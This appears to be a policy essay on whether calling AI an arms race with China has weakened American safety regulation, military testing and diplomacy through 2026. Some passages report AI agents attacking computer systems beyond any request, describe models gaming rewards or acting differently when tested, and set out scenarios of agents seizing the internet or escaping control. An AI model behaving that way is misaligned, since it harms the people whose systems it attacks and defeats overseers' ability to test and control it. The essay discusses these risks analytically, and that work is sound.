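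In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the ban in the Senate, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of copying European regulation. Arbel and Tokson report that advertisements for the ban warned against letting China "get the upper hand".

Companies would have wanted this ban even without competition from China, because fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues) notes that the ban was widely seen as a win for AI companies, which feared that state laws would slow them down. The House vote is also poor evidence that the race argument had persuaded anyone, because the bill also covered taxes, health care and much else. The Republican Marjorie Taylor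 Greene later said she hadn't known the ban was in it.

Senate Republicans tried to save the ban by making it a condition of federal funding. A state that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters of the ban, including Cruz, voted to remove it once they knew they would lose.

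The senators who defeated the ban mostly did not deny that there was a race. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had said at a hearing in May that "we want to win against China", and she worked with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, to remove the ban. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI could copy, and her state, Tennessee, already had a law protecting the musicians. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their power to make such laws. These politicians thought the race justified supporting American AI, but they would not give up rules they wanted because of it.

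Three weeks later the White House published the AI Action Plan, a list of recommendations to federal agencies that could not by itself override state laws. The plan revived part of the defeated ban by recommending that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. Other recommendations were to cut "red tape" and speed up permits for data centres and power plants.

Competition with China explains some parts of the plan better than others. Building power plants faster plausibly helps America compete. But the White House also wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk, and it is hard to see how that would slow China down. Conservatives disliked these references for reasons unrelated to China, and on the day the plan was released, Trump also ordered agencies not to buy "woke" AI models.

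In the plan, the White House also recommended safety measures, including research into how AI systems work and how to control them, tests of advanced models for threats to national security, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. Officials who believed they were in a race still saw some reasons for caution, especially where an accident or an attack would damage national security.

### Does giving up regulation make a country safer?

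Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in detail against using the race to oppose regulation. He accepts that AI matters for national security and asks whether deregulation improves that security. He criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month of extra speed does more for a country's security than any safety rule could. In his view, this belief makes sense only if a faster country can keep its lead, if safety rules slow development enough to matter, and if winning the race adds more to security than it takes away.

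Abiri doubts that a lead would last. The table shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models, using figures he cites from Stanford's 2025 AI Index.

| Test | Earlier American lead | Later American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (users choose the better answer) | 9.3% in January 2024 | 1.7% in February 2025 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 17.5 points at the end of 2023 | 0.3 points at the end of 2024 |
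| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 points at the end of 2023 | 1.6 points at the end of 2024 |

The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. American AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion for Chinese ones.

Arbel and Tokson explain how a leader in AI can help its rivals catch up. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed that a model could improve by spending longer on a problem. Competitors then knew which approach to try, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Leads last longer in stealth aircraft and in the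 machines that print advanced chips, because making them takes manufacturing skills that are hard to copy.

The test scores probably make the gap look smaller than it was. MMLU and MATH have a maximum score, so two good models will get similar results even if one is much better at harder work. Leopold Aschenbrenner also argued that even a lead of a few months might become overwhelming once AI can do AI research. Arbel and Tokson reply that a rival would start catching up as soon as its own systems could improve themselves, and that shortages of chips and electricity would limit both sides. If Aschenbrenner is right, however, Abiri's evidence about past models is of little use in judging the lead that matters most.

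Abiri also argues, largely with examples from other industries, that good rules need not slow innovation much. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months after 2012. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut approval times by 40%. Companies that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.

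These examples support a weaker conclusion than Abiri's. The drug reform let the regulator charge companies fees and hire more staff, so it shows only that a well-funded review is faster than a poorly funded one, not that review is faster than no review. The British regulator chose which companies could take part, and it may have chosen the most promising. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, and cites American banking rules that raised costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

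China is a more relevant example. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese companies must vet their training data and models extensively before release. China narrowed the gap anyway, though Carnegie does not credit the rules for that. Abiri cites Baidu's six-month delay to show that China is no "wild west", but the delay is also a problem for Abiri's argument. If leads last only months, a delay that long could erase a company's whole lead.

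Chinese officials seem to have felt the same pressure. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese policy moving between control and growth since 2017 as the country's view of its technological and economic position changed. In 2023 the government dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept its security assessments and political censorship. So competition may have weakened Chinese rules somewhat without removing them.

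Abiri's last and most important claim is that deregulation makes a country less secure. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Labels that record where an image came from would make such fakes easier to catch, but companies have been slow to adopt them voluntarily. He warns that within a few years AI could help small groups make biological weapons, and that governments would need tests of new models and the power to restrict dangerous ones. Without such rules, an American company could give an attacker a capability that the race was supposed to keep from America's enemies.

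American rules would only partly prevent the misuse of AI. Abiri mentions a Russian intelligence unit that adapted a language model to create fake accounts, and no American law could stop it from using its own copy. Rules for American social networks might still help expose the accounts. His argument is stronger for biological weapons as long as American companies make the most capable models, because American rules can apply to those companies.

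Defenders of the administration can also object that Abiri attacks an extreme position. Few officials think that moving a month faster is worth more than any safety measure, and the Action Plan included some safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The practical dispute is over particular rules, and Abiri's general argument cannot settle whether, for example, a month of testing before release is worth the delay. It does give good reason to reject the claim that every rule will help China.

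### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that claims about an AI race lower the standard of safety that people demand, even when no law changes.

Engineers call that standard a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power, helped develop the methods for setting one. He recommended that the risk from a nuclear power plant should never exceed about one death a year for every 10,000 people, and proposed aiming for much less. Engineers use similar thresholds for equipment. At the strictest of four common levels, a safety device may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest, once in ten.

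Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks and the public's representatives should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say nobody has made this decision for AI. Companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap, and they use the race with China to argue that the danger of moving slowly outweighs the danger of accidents.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies have also changed the meaning of safety terms, which they call "safety revisionism". A safety case is normally a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. An AI company may instead argue that its model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or saying how unlikely it has to be. An official who sees the term "safety case" may then assume that the model has met the usual standard.

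They think the result will weaken the American military. Commercial models learn from public data that an enemy could tamper with, and a model that a soldier uses to choose targets may fail in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal. The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and recommended against using them in operations. In December 2024 the Pentagon nevertheless set up an office for rapid experiments to replace a group that was studying such models. That was before Trump's second term began, so the pressure to move quickly did not come only from his administration.

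Vance said in his Paris speech that building reliable power plants would win the future of AI and "hand-wringing about safety" would not. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that power plants are reliable largely because engineers spend so much time worrying about safety.

But the nuclear comparison also counts against them. Starr developed his strict standards during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so a race does not have to lower standards. The record was worse for weapons than for power plants. A Harvard report that Abiri cites describes nuclear officials who carried out tests without understanding the effects on the atmosphere, because they feared a failure of deterrence more. People may therefore accept more risk where a rival seems dangerous and keep stricter standards elsewhere.

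A defender of the AI companies could add that Starr's methods work best when engineers have many past failures to count. Nobody knows how often an AI system will deceive its makers or help someone design a new virus. Tests of what a model can do are an imperfect substitute for that knowledge, but without them officials would know less. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss many such dangers as speculative, and rapid progress since they wrote has made that position harder to defend.

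The claim that race talk has lowered thresholds is also hard to test, because AI had no agreed threshold to begin with. Khlaaf and Myers West show that AI companies demand less evidence of safety than nuclear engineers do. Race talk is one possible reason, but so are the newness of the technology, the companies' wish to sell their products and the lack of a regulator.

### Does mentioning China change people's minds?

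There appears to be no sound experiment on whether mentioning competition with China changes Americans' support for AI regulation. Such an experiment would describe the same AI safety rule to two randomly chosen groups, mention the competition to only one, and compare their support.

The closest one concerns military spending. For GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), researchers then at Oxford randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to four groups of about 500. The first group read a message from a national security official who wanted America to stay ahead of China. The second read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third read a similar warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people, and the fourth read no message.

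The call to stay ahead of China had little effect on opinion. Musk's warning lowered agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27%, according to the researchers. Hawking's warning described the same danger but had no clear effect, which is a reason not to rely too much on the result for Musk's. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports that between 12% and 14% of each group had no opinion on the spending question, so the messages did not noticeably change who answered.

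A more serious weakness of the experiment as a test of arms-race framing is that the researchers told everyone, including the group that read no message, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. They could therefore compare different messages about a race but not measure the effect of mentioning one. The groups were also fairly small. As a rough guide, an experiment with 500 people in each group can reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question, but could miss a smaller one that would still matter in an election.

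*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* found a clearer effect on a different question. In its experiment, Chinese internet users who were reminded of the AI competition with America, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, became more willing to share personal data with private companies, probably because the reminders stirred national feeling. If Americans react similarly, which is uncertain, talk of a race might make them accept less privacy or weaker safety rules.

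Other kinds of framing can affect Americans' views on AI regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment with 2,142 people and found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating it. But those messages make AI seem more beneficial, while a message about China may make it seem more dangerous as well as more important.

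Polls show that many Americans want their country to lead in AI and also want rules for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people surveyed in the spring of 2025 rated American leadership at least 6 out of 10 in importance. A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) used a different scale and found that 43% called it extremely or very important. The wording may explain most of the difference, since 6 out of 10 is a fairly mild answer.

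RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. It concluded that worry about Chinese AI came mainly from people's views of China. If so, a politician who mentions China may be drawing on an existing fear more than creating a new one.

When pollsters ask people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead, people tend to choose safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll in which a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) describes a similar result, though a group that campaigns for artists' rights paid for that poll. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating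 Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025) reports majority support in both parties for five proposals before Congress, even among people who had heard the argument that regulation might harm innovation.

These polls make it unlikely that race talk had persuaded most voters to give up safety rules by 2026. They don't measure its effect on opinion, because nobody knows how the same people would have answered without hearing it. Race talk could still affect policy by persuading officials, whom these polls did not study, or by giving lobbyists an argument that sounds more patriotic than one about lower costs.

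### State safety laws and chip sales

After the federal ban failed, states continued to regulate AI. On 29 September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers in California to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who warn of serious dangers. Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier. In December Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which has similar requirements for safety plans and incident reports.

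These laws are good evidence that talk of a race did not prevent regulation. They are also milder than SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement and could have made developers pay for some disasters. Fear of China may have contributed to the milder rules, but so did an expert review that Newsom commissioned after his veto and the companies' ordinary objections to cost and liability. The race argument therefore more likely weakened the rules than stopped them, and even that effect is uncertain.

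In December, after Congress had rejected a ban on state AI laws, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. He again cited a race with foreign adversaries. The order is weaker than the ban would have been, because a president cannot cancel a state law by himself.

Chip exports were a different kind of test, because selling advanced chips to China seems to help the other side in the race. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, which it had designed to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of sales in one quarter. In July the administration said it would allow the sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25%.

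People on both sides of this decision said they wanted America to win. Opponents argued that computing power was America's clearest advantage and that chips sold to Chinese companies could help the Chinese military. Most Americans seem to share the second concern. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people by American Compass, a conservative think tank, 70% agreed that the Communist Party controls both companies and the military, so anything that helps one can help the other. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that if Chinese companies couldn't buy American chips, they would buy from Huawei and help it grow. In their view, America would win if the world, including China, built its AI on American chips.

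The administration had other reasons to allow the sales. It was negotiating with Beijing over tariffs and rare earths, the metals that American factories need for magnets and electronics, and officials linked the H20 decision to those talks. Nvidia had lobbied hard, and the government would receive part of the money from the sales. Belief in the race was compatible with both banning the chips in April and allowing their sale in July, so it cannot explain the reversal. The trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying are more likely explanations.

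## Military haste, calls to slow down and talks with China in 2026

The most direct evidence that calling AI an arms race does real harm is a memorandum of 9 January 2026, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a race as his reason for taking more risks with military AI. The memorandum set out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". Two sentences later he told his commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

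### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth wanted the armed forces to be using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for buying models. Officials who needed eight weeks to evaluate a model would have to start before its release, cut the evaluation short or miss the deadline.

His list of "blockers" also includes test and evaluation, certification, the approvals software needs before it can run on military networks, and slow contracting and hiring. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not in a statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called such barriers "operational risks" and said "we are blowing up these barriers".

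The memorandum started seven projects. One gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. Another develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps between finding a target and attacking it. Each project had six months to give its users a first demonstration. Every major part of the department also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), written for defence contractors. Hegseth wanted officials to rank all this work by speed and impact. The measures he listed cover how fast units adopt a system, how much they use it and how it affects their missions, but not errors or accidents.

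Arbel and Tokson take "imperfect alignment" to refer to alignment between humans and AI, but Hegseth may have meant something else. He does not define the phrase, and elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for agreement with the president's plan or his own orders. He could have meant that a project should go ahead before every office has agreed to it, though his orders on testing are clear either way.

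Some of this haste would probably have come without any talk of a race. In the unclassified text, Hegseth names no rival country and says that America already leads. He blames delays on habits left over from older information technology, which any reforming secretary might attack. His ban on models with "ideological 'tuning'" comes from a domestic political dispute. He also ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use", so that suppliers can't forbid legal military uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* asks who then decides what is lawful, since the laboratory, the executive, the courts and Congress all have a claim. The premise of a race matters more to how he ranks the risks, because a race can be a reason to test less, whereas impatience with paperwork is a reason to test faster.

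Defenders of the memorandum have some good replies. Newer models often have fewer faults, so a unit with a two-year-old model isn't obviously safer. Hegseth wanted feedback from users within days. He also wanted systems built from replaceable parts, which would make a bad model easier to remove. The board cannot waive requirements that Congress has written into law.

President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security also calls for more checking. Under Biden, companies volunteered their models for testing by a civilian standards agency. Trump's approach, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, brings the testing in-house and makes proof of safety a contract term. A system has to perform as required, cope with unexpected conditions, follow the commander's intent and remain controllable. These standards could easily conflict with Hegseth's deadline, for example if a model failed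 a check on day 25.

Race thinking therefore changed military policy, at least on paper. To show that it did harm, a critic would need to find a failure, like the V-22 Osprey's, that a skipped test would have caught.

### How a race could end in catastrophe

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argued in May that to win permanently, America would have to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. Otherwise its military lead wouldn't last, because other countries copy new weapons. Chinese leaders who reached the same conclusion might attack while they still could, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that advanced AI would protect America from retaliation, since hackers can't easily reach nuclear systems that are not on a network.

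This argument is strong against promising victory but weaker against wanting to be ahead. The United States has led in stealth aircraft for decades, and that lead has been useful even though it hasn't ended any rivalry. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead in AI has some value. They object that politicians treat that lead as worth any cost, when governments normally weigh the costs and benefits of a new drug or a power plant.

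In October, Rendall and colleagues gave further reasons why a race might lead to war even if nobody planned one. Inspectors can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so two governments might both expect to win a confrontation. Hackers might already have taken control of some of one side's forces without that side knowing. Military AI would also leave leaders less time to think, and a weaker nuclear power might let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous.

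Rendall and colleagues are less sure about a deliberate attack on a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if one side's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

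Their last danger, loss of control, can arise without hostility between states. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Tests are less informative when a model can tell it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. Researchers need time to solve these problems, and a race gives them less. The outcome for everyone may also depend on the least careful competitor, because one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to endanger everyone.

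All of these dangers depend partly on competition that would exist whatever people called it, and partly on what leaders believe about that competition.

| Danger | What real competition contributes | What race talk could add |
|---|---|---|
| China overtakes America | Chinese companies are already building advanced models | Chinese leaders may start pursuing superintelligence because Americans say the race is on |
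| War | Neither side can measure the other's AI reliably | The claim that the winner takes everything makes a rival's lead look worth attacking |
| Loss of control | Companies hurry to win customers and investors | Officials may accept a higher risk because they think defeat would be worse |
| Machines making decisions to kill | Machines react faster than people in battle | Commanders may hand over decisions before any enemy forces them to |

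Calling AI an arms race probably matters least on the battlefield. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Because they are at war, both countries would have reason to use such drones even if nobody called AI an arms race.

Words could matter much more to whether officials see defeat as worse than disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". The three fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. In the 2013 race model, such reasoning would count as greater enmity, which makes competitors take fewer precautions.

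The evidence that American talk of an AI arms race could push China into one is weaker. Rendall and colleagues say Beijing may feel compelled to join a race if the idea takes hold, but that is a forecast. Chinese leaders also have American chip controls to react to, and they would resent those whether or not anyone called AI an arms race.

Rendall and colleagues think the remedy most likely to succeed is sharing methods for aligning AI. This could work even between rivals, because no government gains if another loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. But unlike a lock, which doesn't make a bomb more powerful, a method that makes AI follow instructions also makes it more useful to an army, so governments might keep their best methods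 secret.

### Does speed help the country that hurries?

Katja Grace, who made the case for slowing down AI in 2022, doubts that racing is good even for the racer. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) points out that people can race when nothing in their situation rewards it. For example, chess champions who competed hard at chess at an event where all the prizes were for checkers would be making a mistake. She compares countries building AI to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

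In a 2023 article for TIME, Katja Grace compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person is tempted to sprint for fear that somebody else will. She said whether sprinting makes sense depends on several things, including how much safer a slower pace is and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

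A calculation with invented numbers shows how these combine. Suppose that a country which goes slowly has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, and that the chance of anyone losing control is 10%. If the country hurries, it has a 70% chance of being first, but the chance of losing control rises to 30%. As in the 2013 race model, score its own safe success as 1, a loss of control as 0 and a rival's safe success as 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The expected payoffs are

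going slowly: 0.9 × (1 − 0.5*e*)

hurrying: 0.7 × (1 − 0.3*e*)

Going slowly is better as long as enmity, *e*, is below about 0.83. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, going slowly has an expected payoff of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for hurrying. At an enmity of 1, going slowly has a payoff of 0.45 and hurrying 0.49, so a government that thought a Chinese victory as bad as extinction would hurry, even though hurrying tripled the risk of losing control.

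Grace's argument therefore works for most levels of hostility in this example but fails at the highest ones. Race talk could do harm by raising officials' hostility to those levels. But if a Chinese victory really would be as bad as extinction, the people saying so would be describing the situation correctly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

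Grace also separates the interests of a country from those of the people who build its AI. Most citizens don't care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors may care a great deal. She thinks talk of an arms race strengthens their claim that they have to go fast.

### The September argument over slowing down

On 8 September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, dates the public argument from that post, which had 172 million views within about a week. People were already worried because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging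 Face.

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

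Amodei wanted every leading company to let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-level access, and he committed Anthropic to this at once. Next, he wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Coordination with authoritarian governments would follow as far as possible.

According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Yet in May Anthropic had described Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model quality. If the lead were six months, American companies could slow down by only six months before China caught up, much less than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

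This may help explain why Amodei also wanted to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres. Belief in a race thus limited even a proposal to slow down. Part of that limit came from real competition, since Chinese companies would probably have kept working while American ones paused.

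Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the proposal, but President Trump did not. He told reporters in Ireland that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that the government could add "guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said more explicitly that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with the president.

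Johnson used the race as a direct argument against a safety law, but this may have changed nothing. Trump had opposed most AI regulation since his first day back in office. He also said the dangers people described "won't happen", and soon afterwards spoke of a "sick conspiracy", according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026). A president who doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to slow down, whether or not he is worried about China.

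Other critics thought Amodei's proposal gave too much weight to his own company or to China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and the leading company loses least from a slowdown that keeps companies in the same order. That is a reason to want outside rules, but it doesn't make the warning false. Altman also backed the plan, at a time when OpenAI was losing by Karpf's account.

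Bauschard accepted that America could not stop while China continued, but complained that Amodei never explained what a Chinese "lead" would consist of. China might put AI into more factories while America had the better model for mathematics, and neither advantage would by itself defeat an army. Military drones also require minerals, factories and trained engineers. He added that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window", which might tempt it to move against Taiwan.

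Bauschard also accused Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI would escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the same alignment risks, and he discusses Chinese military power as something that might follow if the projects avoided those risks.

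### How China responded

The Chinese commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Admiral Tirpitz similarly dismissed Churchill's proposal to pause shipbuilding in 1912.

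Stan reports what three Chinese researchers told the newspaper. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei accepted the eventual need to cooperate with China while asking for restrictions to slow the country down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models that anyone can download. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation.

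Some American specialists on China had already made similar complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, the newsletter Jeffrey Ding founded, compared the claims in the company's May paper on competition with China to religious doctrine, held with more confidence than the facts allowed.

Amodei had used the language of rivalry, but he had also asked for restrictions on chips, which alone would have annoyed Beijing. Nobody knows how the ministry would have answered an essay that left out the restrictions, so it is unclear whether race talk spoiled a chance for cooperation. Amodei was also a private citizen, with no power to offer China anything in return.

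The disagreement over China continued in Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November (Amodei, 2026). He proposed principles for AI legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. He still thought a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Lifland (2026) replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and plans for advanced AI. He thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that America was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless,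 he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing.

Amodei and Lifland agree that America should not simply let China win. They disagree about how long alignment will take and what China would do if America paused first. Lifland's plan would at least test China's response, though America would lose some of its lead. Race talk makes such a test politically difficult because opponents can call any pause surrender.

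### Talks and restraint

Talk of a race had not stopped the American and Chinese governments from meeting. Xi Jinping was due at the White House later in September, and Superville and Tang expected the talks to cover AI. But in June Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, had seen little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. In early December Lifland was still urging Washington to negotiate a slowdown, so the year's diplomacy had not yet produced one.

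Chinese and Western scientists had already warned together that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and had urged governments to prepare. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who work in Canada, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science in May 2024.

Leading scientists in China and the West were evidently still discussing the danger together, despite years of American talk of an AI race. But they wrote their paper as individuals, and it committed neither government to anything.

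Governments have made slow progress on autonomous weapons, the subject of the open letter that AI researchers signed in 2015. They began discussing these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014, and five years later the participating countries, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, which are not binding, the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for decisions to use them. States that compete in weapons can therefore still negotiate about them, but in the five years these talks took, an army that kept to Hegseth's 30-day schedule could replace its AI models many times.

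Companies sometimes hold back too. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, released larger versions in stages, and waited until November to publish the full model. It used the time to look for signs of misuse.

OpenAI's patience in 2019 is poor evidence of what a company would do now, because competition between AI companies was much weaker then. Anthropic's more recent promise to admit outside evaluators suggests that a leading company will accept some checks before its competitors do, though the evaluators' presence alone would not slow its work.

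### Calls for tighter chip controls

The original chip controls covered exports, so Chinese companies could still use advanced American chips remotely in foreign data centres. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to such remote access, but it did not become law that year.

In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to act on remote access, an idea that already had backing in Congress.

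Such a restriction could both help and hurt safety. A wider American lead would give American companies more room for caution, if they chose to use it. But Chinese officials, who had already accused Washington of seeking technological hegemony, would have another reason to distrust an American offer to slow down together.
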